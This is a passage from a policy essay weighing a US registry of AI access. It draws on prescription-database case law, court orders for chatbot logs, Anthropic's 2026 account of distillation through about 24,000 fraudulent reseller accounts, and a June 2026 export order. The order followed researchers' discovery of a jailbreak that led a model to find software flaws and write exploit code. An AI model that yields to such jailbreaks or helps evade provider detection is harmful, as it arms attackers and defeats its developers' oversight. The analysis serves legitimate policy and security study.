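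The Court did not decide what the Constitution requires if a state discloses such data without justification, or whether a system without comparable security would be lawful. Justice Brennan joined the opinion but warned that central storage and easy access "vastly increase the potential for abuse" of computerised data. He would not rule out a future need for "some curb on such technology".

New York's safeguards were very different from those of a modern programme such as Ohio's, where software runs most of the searches. *Whalen* therefore gives clearer support for states' power to keep a central file than for the way they now use one.

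### Oregon against the DEA

*Whalen* did not settle when investigators may search the records. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so police usually need a warrant, which a judge issues if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. The DEA prefers an administrative subpoena, a demand for records that it can issue without asking a judge.

Oregon's law allowed investigators to see a patient's records only with a court order based on probable cause. In September 2012 the DEA subpoenaed the records of one patient and two doctors. Oregon refused and asked a federal court to say what it had to do. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), four patients and a doctor joined the case and argued that the DEA needed a warrant.

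In *Oregon Prescription Drug Monitoring Program v. United States Drug Enforcement Administration* (2014), Judge Haggerty ruled that the DEA's subpoenas for prescription records violated the Fourth Amendment. Two of the patients took testosterone for what doctors then called gender identity disorder, so anyone who saw their prescriptions could work out the diagnosis. Haggerty found it hard to think of more private information.

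The DEA had relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people who voluntarily give information to someone else cannot expect it to stay private from the government. The Supreme Court applied this rule to bank records in 1976 and to dialled telephone numbers in 1979. Haggerty answered that prescriptions are more private than bank records, and that patients do not volunteer them to the state, because the law requires pharmacies to report them and a patient can avoid this only by going without treatment or leaving Oregon. He did not decide whether the DEA could lawfully get the same information from individual pharmacies.

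The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed him without deciding whether he was right about privacy. Judge McKeown (2017), in *Oregon Prescription Drug Monitoring Program v. U.S. Drug Enforcement Administration*, held that the ACLU and the patients lacked standing to bring the claim, because the DEA had not asked for their records and the fear that it might was not a concrete enough injury.

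This rule makes the privacy question very hard to raise. As Haggerty had noted, the DEA does not tell people it is investigating them. Patients are therefore unlikely to learn that it wants their records in time to object, and they have no standing if they merely worry that it might.

McKeown also held that federal drug law overrides Oregon's requirement of a court order. The state can still refuse to comply with a subpoena, which forces the DEA to ask a judge to enforce it. She called this option "a critical safeguard", but it is limited because the judge mainly asks whether the agency has the authority to investigate and whether the records are relevant, which is much easier to show than probable cause.

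### New Hampshire loses on privacy

The First Circuit, which covers four New England states and Puerto Rico, has ruled that patients have no reasonable expectation of privacy in prescription monitoring records. In June 2018 the DEA subpoenaed Michelle Ricco Jonas, the manager of New Hampshire's programme, for one person's records. State law required a court order based on probable cause, and she refused. In *United States Department of Justice v. Michelle Ricco Jonas*, Chief Judge Howard (2022) ruled that Ricco Jonas had to comply because of this lack of privacy protection.

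Howard's main reason was that the government closely regulates pharmacies. Federal law already requires them to record much the same details, keep those records for at least two years and let the DEA inspect those records without a warrant. The state database only gathers them in one place. He also applied the third-party doctrine, because a patient hands a prescription to a pharmacist much as a customer hands financial papers to a bank. In his view, the records reveal at most a diagnosis or several possible ones, far less than a log of someone's movements would.

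The decision did not settle whether federal law overrides New Hampshire's court-order rule, because Ricco Jonas had dropped that argument on appeal. It also did not settle whether a state official may assert a patient's privacy rights.

Haggerty and Howard drew opposite conclusions from compulsory reporting. Haggerty took it to mean that patients had not chosen to share their records, while Howard took it to mean that patients could be certain the government would receive them. Howard's reasoning is circular if taken far enough, because a legislature could remove the privacy of almost anything by requiring people to report it. He partly avoids this problem by pointing out that the government has had access to prescription records for decades, but a new registry of AI use would have no such history.

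### A search of 480 fire department employees

In April 2013, opioids and sedatives went missing from ambulances near Salt Lake City. James Woods, a detective in the suburb of Cottonwood Heights, got a list of the 480 fire department employees who had access to the ambulances. He looked up all of them in Utah's prescription database, hoping to find people who seemed dependent on opioids. State law at the time let police do this without a warrant.

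The search led him to suspect two men, Ryan Pyle and Marlon Jones. Prosecutors never charged either man with the thefts. Both faced unrelated charges of prescription fraud, which were later dismissed, the Associated Press (2017) reported.

Searching prescription records was a poor way to find a thief. Someone who steals opioids from an ambulance may have no prescription for them, while a firefighter recovering from a back injury would stand out. As with risk scores, the search was likely to produce mostly false alarms.

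Pyle and Jones sued. Judge Murphy (2017), writing for the Tenth Circuit in *Pyle v. Woods*, held that Woods had qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law. Woods qualified because no court had ruled such a search unconstitutional by 2013. Murphy expressly declined to say whether the search was unconstitutional. The claims against the city also failed, because Pyle had not notified the state's attorney general and Jones had not alleged facts showing that the search was city policy.

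Unlike the Oregon patients, the two men knew that someone had searched their records, but they still did not get an answer on whether the search was constitutional.

Utah later began requiring police to get a warrant. But a federal court in Utah ruled in 2017 that the DEA could keep using subpoenas, and the Justice Department then sued for access in Colorado while investigating two pharmacies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Medical Prescription Warrantless Searches Get New Challenge*. A state's privacy protections for patients therefore restrain its own police more reliably than they restrain federal agents.

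### The Virginia ransom demand

On 30 April 2009 a hacker broke into Virginia's prescription database and left a ransom note. The hacker claimed to have 8,257,378 patient records and 35,548,087 prescriptions, and threatened to sell them to the highest bidder unless the state paid $10 million within seven days. *Rick Scott cites Virginia drug database failure in congressional testimony* (Sharockman, 2011) reports that Governor Tim Kaine refused to pay and that the deadline passed without noticeable incident.

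Virginia confirmed the break-in but could not say whether the hacker had seen any patient's records. It wrote to about 530,000 people whose social security numbers might have been exposed, according to SC Media's *Virginia notifies breach victims*. The attack disabled the responsible department's computers for weeks. Dissent (2010) noted in *(update) Hacker remains at large year after cyberattack on Va. data* that a year later investigators had neither a suspect nor evidence that anyone had misused the data.

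The evidence in this case supports a break-in and a threat but not a confirmed theft, though people often cite it as the theft of eight million patients' records. Florida's governor, Rick Scott, did so before Congress in 2011 while arguing that his own state's new database endangered privacy. The uncertainty was harmful too, because the state whose database was broken into had to warn half a million people without knowing whether they were in danger.

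The breach also shows why Brennan worried about computers. In 1977 a thief in Albany would have had to get into a locked cabinet and carry away the tapes, but by 2009 a stranger could try to steal such records over the internet.

### Uses beyond opioids

Testosterone prescriptions were an example in the Oregon case, and California has since stopped pharmacies from reporting them. The DEA's power to subpoena any record it considers relevant to a drug investigation may help explain that decision.

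The federal government has also demanded hospitals' records on the treatment of transgender minors. In September 2025 a federal court in Massachusetts quashed one of these subpoenas (Chan, Bonomo and Butze, 2025, *Mass. Ruling May Pave New Avenue To Target Subpoenas*). The court found the demand too broad and also relied on public statements by the executive branch that suggested an improper motive. In June 2026 government lawyers filed an appeal in a dispute over a subpoena to Rhode Island Hospital (Shumate, Campbell and colleagues, 2026, *Brief for Appellant*).

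These cases concern hospital files, which are more detailed than the state databases, but they show that a court may consider why the government wants medical records. That protection depends on officials having said something in public that reveals their motives, so it would do little against an agency that kept its motives private.

### Location data and stored documents

Two Supreme Court decisions on mobile phones are now the starting point for any argument about AI records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that police conducted a search when they obtained seven days of a suspect's location data from his phone company. It refused to apply the third-party doctrine because the data revealed so much and because people cannot realistically live without a phone.

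In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court extended this to a much shorter period and to an optional service. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union, police obtained a warrant requiring Google to identify phones that had been within 150 metres. Google supplied anonymous data on 19 users, then more data on nine of them, and finally named three, including Okello Chatrie. Six of the nine justices concluded that this was a search, although the data covered only about two hours and Chatrie had switched on the location service himself. They did not decide whether the warrant was valid.

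Google's first list contained no names. The Utah search was cruder in that Woods started with the names of all 480 employees, and no judge reviewed his plan.

*Chatrie* weakens Howard's use of the third-party doctrine but does not overturn his ruling. The U.S. Supreme Court again distinguished location data from bank records, to which Howard had compared prescriptions. His argument based on close regulation also still stands.

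For prompts, however, the decision greatly helps users. Its official summary compares location histories to emails, documents and photographs, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when Google stores them. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), Justice Gorsuch reached the same result by treating the data as Chatrie's property, in effect an electronic diary. A saved conversation with an AI model resembles an email or a diary more than a prescription. The Court has not ruled on chatbot logs, but police who obtain them without a warrant now take a considerable legal risk.

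### Compulsory reports and inspections on demand

Unlike these searches, a registry would require providers to report all the time, without a particular suspect in mind. The best precedent is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that made banks report large cash transactions to the government. The threshold for domestic transactions was then $10,000. The Court did not decide whether those reports violated customers' own rights, because none of the customers who sued claimed to have made such a transaction. Justice Powell, who joined the majority, added that much wider reporting would raise difficult questions, since spending can reveal a person's associations and beliefs.

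*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) limits officials' access to records that a business keeps. Los Angeles required hotels to record their guests' details and show the register to any police officer who asked. The Supreme Court left the record-keeping requirement in place but struck down the inspection rule because it gave hotels no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they were punished for refusing it.

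The Court also refused to treat hotels as a closely regulated industry, saying it had recognised only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. An AI provider would have a good argument that its industry is not closely regulated either, so Howard's main reason for allowing access to prescription records would be hard to apply.

No court has considered an access registry, but these cases suggest how its fields might fare:

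| Record | Closest precedent | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly token totals for large customers | Bank reports in *Shultz* | Government can probably require them |
| Time and length of every session | Between *Shultz* and *Carpenter* | Uncertain |
| Declared purpose | *Whalen*, but with a stronger speech claim | Uncertain |
| Prompts and answers | Stored documents in *Chatrie* | Government probably needs a warrant |

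A central registry could also bypass the protection in *Patel*. A provider that receives a demand for its logs can challenge it before a judge. Once the provider has sent a copy to the government, officials can search that copy without the provider knowing, as Woods did in Utah. The law creating a registry would therefore need its own rule on searches, requiring a log of every query and a court order for investigators. Congress should write this rule, because the DEA cases show that a state's rule may not bind federal agencies.

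### Why prompts raise questions of speech

The patients in *Whalen* also claimed a right to anonymity. They relied on *NAACP v. Alabama*, in which the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing a civil rights organisation to hand over its membership lists. According to a Berkman Klein Center summary of privacy cases, disclosure was likely to make it harder for the members to promote their beliefs.

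The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the patients' claim in a footnote. It said the earlier cases protected people who associate for "advancing ideas and airing grievances", not people who want anonymity during medical treatment. That distinction works against a registry of prompts. Unlike a record of an oxycodone prescription, a prompt can advance ideas or air grievances, because people use AI models to draft political leaflets, complaints about employers and letters to newspapers.

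A registry with only names and token totals would reveal much less, because it would not show what customers used the models for. But adding a purpose field could show what some of them, such as campaign groups and newspapers, were working on.

The Supreme Court has since been stricter about bulk collection that affects freedom of association. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), it struck down a California rule that charities must give the state the names of their major donors, even though the state was supposed to keep the names confidential. California had rarely used the lists to investigate fraud, and the Court said the collection had to be narrowly tailored to its purpose. In *Whalen*, the Court had upheld the collection of prescription records that had been used in only two investigations in 20 months. A registry's survival could therefore depend on whether judges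 regard it as a trade record or as a record of people's speech and associations.

The government could reasonably reply that most AI use has nothing to do with politics, that customers already give their names to providers, and that *Whalen* requires more than fear of disclosure. Opponents would need evidence that the registry had stopped people from asking questions. But giving a company a name to buy a service is different from having the company pass that name to the state.

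### How courts and police have reached chatbot logs

Courts and investigators have already obtained AI conversations without a registry. In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had chosen to delete. The order came in a copyright case that the New York Times brought, and the users were not parties to it. It did not cover business customers with zero data retention, which means the provider stores no prompts or answers. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September. The court later ordered the company to give the newspaper's side 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

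Police have used warrants to seek AI users' records. In October 2025 Forbes reported on what it called the first known federal warrant for OpenAI's data on the person who had entered particular prompts. Homeland Security agents were looking for the administrator of child abuse websites, who had told an undercover agent about prompts he had typed into ChatGPT. The agents asked OpenAI whose account the prompts came from, although they seem to have identified their suspect by other means.

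Investigators can also find conversations on a suspect's own devices. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that legal privilege did not protect documents a fraud defendant had created with Claude while preparing his defence. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic had warned users in its privacy policy that it might disclose their data to the authorities. The decision was about privilege, so it does not settle whether police need a warrant to get such conversations from a provider.

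In the ChatGPT warrant, investigators used known words to look for an unknown person. NC Criminal Law suggests that *Chatrie* may affect similar warrants that require Google to identify who searched for a particular phrase. Such a warrant might identify one suspect if the phrase is unusual, but with a common phrase the provider would have to search everyone's conversations and might name thousands of people who had asked an innocent question. A registry that stored prompts could be used to fulfil such a request for every provider at once, which would be impossible if it held only names and token totals.

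## The 24,000 false accounts found at Anthropic in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using false accounts to copy the abilities of its model Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies could not have bought it openly.

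The 24,000 false accounts are the closest thing to large-scale doctor shopping that an AI provider has documented. The case is a good test of whether an access registry would detect a buyer who splits purchases among many accounts.

### What the companies wanted

The companies used Claude's answers to train their own models, a method called distillation. A developer sends a strong model many prompts, saves the answers, and trains a weaker model on them until the weaker model gives similar answers. This doesn't require a copy of the stronger model.

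AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and Anthropic considers this legitimate. It objects to competitors distilling Claude without permission, because this gives them abilities that would cost far more to develop from scratch. It also argues that the copies are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons.

MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, mostly about coding and using software tools. Moonshot made over 3.4 million, which also covered data analysis and computer vision. DeepSeek made over 150,000. In some of these it had Claude grade answers, and in others it asked for politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still collecting answers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to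 it within 24 hours.

The companies reached Claude through resellers that open accounts in bulk under false identities and pass on their customers' requests. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, the network replaced it.

### Later cases

Anthropic's next accusation was against Alibaba. In a letter to US lawmakers dated 10 June, it described 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese companies. It attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days. The June and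 September figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they cannot be added together.

Other providers have had similar trouble. The Hacker News reported that Google disclosed that its Gemini models had received more than 100,000 prompts aimed at extracting their reasoning abilities.

Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and had saved the exchanges for training. One request contained working passwords for a Russian government database, and another contained surveillance footage of a single person in Chengdu. A registry that stored prompts would also have collected this material and recorded it under the name of a false account holder.

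### The replies

Babu reports in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Reuters in February. Alibaba did not immediately respond in June either.

The dispute became more public in July, after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, had accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model. According to *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, from the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days must be a Guinness record. But 1 July seems to be when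 Anthropic restored access to Fable after a US government restriction, so Moonshot may have had longer than he suggested.

Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers thought the claim lacked evidence. China's Ministry of Commerce made the same objection in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), saying that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and have no legal backing. It added that many American companies distil Chinese models.

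Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), backed the accusations on 8 September in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. They named six companies and said the Chinese government was probably aware of what they were doing. China's foreign ministry called on the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

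The ministry is right that distillation is common, but calling the technique neutral does not address the charge that the companies used accounts opened with false identities and stolen payment cards. Anthropic has not published the account records outsiders would need to check its findings. Still, the evidence for those accounts is better than the evidence for the agencies' claim that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable. In September, Anthropic described campaigns against Opus, a less powerful line of models, and named Fable as a target only of another company, Zhipu.

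### About 670 exchanges per account

The February total is large, but each account's share of it was small:

16,000,000 exchanges ÷ 24,000 accounts = about 670 exchanges per account

Anthropic did not say how long the campaigns lasted. If they lasted six months, the average account's 670 exchanges would be fewer than four a day. A registry would probably count tokens instead of exchanges, but that would not make the accounts much easier to notice. Assuming 5,000 tokens per exchange, the average account would have used 3.35 million tokens in total. A call centre that uses a billion tokens a month would use about 300 times that amount each month. A registry limited to large customers, the kind courts seem most likely to allow, would not include the average account.

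The average conceals big differences. Moonshot used only "hundreds" of accounts, so each of them must have made more than 3,400 exchanges on average. The later cases, for which Anthropic gave dates, allow a daily figure:

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | almost 25,000 | 28.8 million | about 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | about 860 |
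| Moonshot, ten days | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | about 6 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | about 13 |

Only Alibaba's busiest day looks unusual, and even 860 exchanges might come from a small software company. Coding tools send a new request at each step of a task, so one programmer can make hundreds in a day. A threshold low enough to catch the other accounts would flag a large share of ordinary customers.

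### How Anthropic linked the accounts

To trace the accounts, Anthropic relied on details that most of the proposed registry would not contain. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. Request metadata, the technical information sent with each request, led Anthropic to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's traffic matched its published product plans. Network addresses provided further links, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

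Anthropic also looked at the prompts. A request for careful data analysis is unremarkable on its own but unusual when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it.

| Evidence | Would a registry of customer, volume and purpose hold it? |
|---|---|
| Shared payment methods | Only if it also collected payment details |
| Network addresses | No |
| Request metadata that identifies staff | No |
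| Coordinated timing | No, if it held monthly totals |
| Repetitive prompts | No |
| The same actor at several companies | Only if the actor used the same name at each |

An official looking at this registry would see about 24,000 apparently unrelated customers, most of them small, with whatever purposes they had chosen to declare. Payment details would help officials link accounts that shared a card. Network addresses would help more, but they can show roughly where people are when they use a model, and the registry would hold them for millions of innocent customers.

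Even with better data, a registry could not always tie an account to one actor. When Anthropic closed one group of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic moved to a second group, and some accounts in that group also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Resellers also have many ordinary customers. According to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), professors, students, programmers and hobbyists in China buy access this way, often at 70% to 90% below the official price. They are breaking Anthropic's rules, but most are presumably not training a rival model, so a registry that listed every user of such an account as part of a distillation campaign would be wrong about most of them.

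For this reason Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious activity to an organisation instead of banning accounts one at a time. A registry could record the findings of such an investigation but could not replace it.

A company can also distil Claude without opening an account. Some resellers save their customers' exchanges with Claude and sell them, and Anthropic found exchanges bought this way in the training data of another Chinese company, SenseTime. A registry would miss these sales, just as a prescription database misses tablets that a patient gives to a friend.

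### Compared with a patient who uses several doctors

A patient who gets oxycodone from ten doctors keeps each purchase small enough to look normal. The state database can usually add the purchases together because the patient gives the same name and date of birth each time. The 24,000 accounts had no such details in common.

A pharmacy can also ask customers for identification in person. This check is far from perfect, as the Tennessee group that bought cold medicine under false names showed, but the group still had to send someone into a shop for every purchase. Opening thousands of AI accounts requires no visits. Online identity checks should make it more expensive, and Anthropic can require one when an account shows signs of abuse. But Uren reports that the resellers have found ways past these checks too.

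An even more important difference is that Anthropic already had the records of all 24,000 accounts. Pooling records solved the doctors' problem because they lacked each other's. Anthropic had difficulty working out which accounts belonged together, and sending the same list of names to a government would not have made that easier.

Pooling records could still help with activity at other companies. The NSA, CISA and FBI say the Chinese companies spread their requests across several providers and resellers so that none would see the whole campaign. The agencies recommend comparing activity across model providers, cloud platforms and the services that offer many companies' models through one account.

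### What the companies already share

American AI companies have a channel for some of this. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, signed a voluntary agreement to share information about serious risks from frontier models. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six participants: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

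The agreement covers three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, such as ways to get past their safeguards; threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them; and dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, including detecting threats and testing models.

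Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged safety protocols, collections of prompts that defeat safeguards, and information about security vulnerabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The agreement also lets them share information about possible threat actors, which is the part most like a registry.

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies had begun using the Forum to detect distillation. Distillation fits the agreement's definition of a threat if the accounts used for it are unauthorised. But detecting it moves the Forum closer to protecting its members' commercial interests. The Forum's description of the agreement, published in May, does not mention distillation.

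Most of what members share is technical and does not concern individuals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Privacy Notice*. In limited circumstances, though, it may include online identifiers, timestamps, and information about users' prompts and the model's answers. People can ask to see, correct or delete data about themselves, but the Forum may refuse, for example if it considers a request unreasonable or cannot confirm who is asking. The notice sets no fixed period for keeping the data and allows disclosure to police in response to a valid legal demand. So this voluntary scheme can hold more revealing information about a suspected user than a registry of names and token totals would, although it should cover far fewer people.

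### Whether voluntary sharing is enough

The case for leaving the matter to the companies is that they can exchange the evidence that links false accounts. A network address or payment detail found by one company can help another search its own logs the same day. The companies need to do this only for suspicious accounts, and everyone else's names stay out of government files. Governments still receive some information, since Anthropic says it gives technical indicators to the relevant authorities as well as to other AI companies and cloud providers.

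The Frontier Model Forum also argues that voluntary sharing depends on trust and should stay separate from compulsory reporting. If telling a competitor about a weakness created a duty to report it to a regulator, companies would share less. This worry is reasonable for reports of a company's own failures, but less convincing for reports of false accounts, where the company is the victim and has little to fear from a regulator.

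The obvious weakness is that not every major provider takes part. The agencies list Grok among the models that Chinese companies distilled, but its developer, SpaceXAI, is not one of the six participants. A banned customer could therefore go to a major provider that has not received the warning. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies and to build channels with governments, but participation is voluntary. Uren doubts that sharing information will achieve much in any case, because reselling access is so profitable that sellers will adapt.

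People wrongly suspected of distillation have few protections. The privacy notice contains no promise to tell users when a company has shared their data, so they may not know to ask for a correction. It also provides no independent appeal against an account closure based on that data. The Forum's progress update gives no figures for how many accounts members reported to each other, how many they closed as a result or how often they were wrong.

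Oversight matters more here than in most kinds of threat sharing, because the companies that decide who is distilling compete with the suspects. A start-up that sends Claude thousands of similar prompts to compare Claude with its own model could look like a distiller, and the Forum's members would lose little by shutting it out. The Forum says its procedures ensure that members comply with competition law, but outsiders cannot easily check how members use a warning.

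On this evidence, distillation is a weak reason to build a registry of every customer, since the registry would lack most of the details that exposed the false accounts. It is a better reason to regulate the information that companies already share. A law could require companies to tell customers when their account was closed because of a shared warning, unless an investigation is under way, and to let those customers appeal to someone outside the industry. It could also require yearly figures on warnings, closures and mistakes.

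## The June 2026 order to cut off foreign users of two Claude models

In June 2026 the US government ordered that foreign users be cut off from two of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone. The false accounts it had found earlier that year showed that the name on a customer record can be wrong, but even with correct names, Anthropic could not have used its records to determine whom to cut off in June.

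### From release to shutdown

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to show their most powerful models to the government before release. *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, describes the review as voluntary and lasting up to 30 days. Security agencies use a classified testing process to decide which models qualify, and the government can select "trusted partners" to get a model early.

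A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model with different safeguards. Fable was for the public and refused most requests related to hacking. Mythos refused fewer and was available only to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks, through a programme called Project Glasswing. An official said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

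The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that got past Fable's safeguards. The jailbreak led Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

On Friday 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export the models or transfer them within the country. He feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use them, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and barred access by every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees.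 Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that night, three days after Fable's public release.

Anthropic and the government still disagree about whether the jailbreak justified the order. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company later tested eight other models, some of them much weaker than Fable, and reported that all of them could produce the same exploit code. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a congressional committee that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks. The government does not appear to have published that assessment, so outsiders have very little evidence to weigh against Anthropic's detailed technical claims, which the company had an obvious interest in making.

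Kessler also explained that the order could arrive so suddenly because it was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary licence applications, but they do not have to approve these letters.

### The fact missing from the records

Anthropic explained the shutdown in its post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), saying it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". A provider can usually estimate a customer's location from a network address or a payment card, but location doesn't establish nationality. Judged by location, a French engineer living in Boston looks the same as her American neighbour, and an American on holiday in Paris looks foreign.

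The order covered the engineer in Boston because US export law has long included the concept of a deemed export, in which letting a foreign national use controlled technology inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The usual rules treat permanent residents like citizens, but it is not clear whether the June order did.

Business customers were harder still. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned affected companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that checking logins might not be enough. A company could also breach the controls through a tool with Fable built into it, or through an automated system that sent a foreign employee's request to the model.

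Suppose a hospital in Ohio buys scheduling software that uses Fable, and a Canadian nurse on a work visa asks it to rearrange her shifts. To learn her nationality, Anthropic would have to ask its customer, the software company, which would have to ask the hospital. The hospital probably knows, because US employers must check that new staff are allowed to work. But it has no reason to send its personnel files to a software supplier, and most people would be alarmed if it did.

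The number of users made a quick nationality check even less realistic. Anthropic described Fable as a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If 200 million people had to prove their nationality, a check that was 99% accurate would misclassify two million of them.

An access registry that recorded customer, volume and purpose would not have solved this, even if every entry were accurate. Before NPLEx connected shops, each one could at least enforce the limit on cold medicine for its own sales, but Anthropic could not comply in part because every foreign user it missed would be a breach.

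A government could add nationality to the registry in advance. That would create a list of foreigners and their use of AI, which is much more sensitive than a list of customers. It would also be a poor defence against the danger Lutnick described, because an intelligence service can buy access through a reseller under an American name. A nationality rule would reliably stop only people who answered honestly. The June order also stopped Anthropic's own foreign engineers from working on the models.

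### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed some organisations to use Mythos again. His letter removed the licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex and for their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access. The annex listed more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

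Exempting the listed institutions was a sensible fix, because the rule now depended on which organisation held an account, and Anthropic knew that. A bank on the list did not have to separate its Indian programmers from its American ones. But everyone else still needed a licence, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. A list of institutions was also no use for Fable, which was meant for the general public.

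Even an organisation's name may not give officials all the information they want. Semafor had earlier reported American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company. A provider can look up whether a customer is South Korean, but whether it is "too closely linked to China" is a judgement that nobody can record consistently without a definition.

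The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports the terms in Lutnick's letter. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models and fix them, work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones, and tell the government about any malicious activity. The department may require a licence again if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

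Anthropic described its commitments in more detail. It promised officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, with staff to help test both. It would notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share its threat reports before publishing them, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It would also help develop a voluntary security standard for the industry.

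Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to block the technique Amazon had found. Anthropic reports that the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Neither account of the settlement mentions nationality checks. The order originally restricted who could use Fable, but the settlement limited what Fable would do for any user. This limit is much easier to apply because the provider's software can examine a request but can't determine the citizenship of the person who typed it. However, the software now also refuses some programmers' innocent requests.

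The promise to report malicious activity also gives the government some of what it might want from a registry, but only about customers suspected of misuse. Its value will depend on details that neither Lutnick nor Anthropic has explained publicly, such as what counts as malicious and whether Anthropic must name the account holder.

### Identity documents and the July policy

A new Anthropic privacy policy took effect on 8 July, a week after Fable came back. Under it, the company may ask some users to prove their age or identity. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* suggested the aim might be to make the two models available again.

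The dates are evidence against this. VPN Central's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users* reports that Anthropic published the policy on 8 June. That was the day before it released the models and four days before the order. The policy is also a poor fit for the order. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* explains that it covers only the consumer Free, Pro and Max plans. It excludes business plans and the developer platform, so it would not have applied to the nurse in Ohio.

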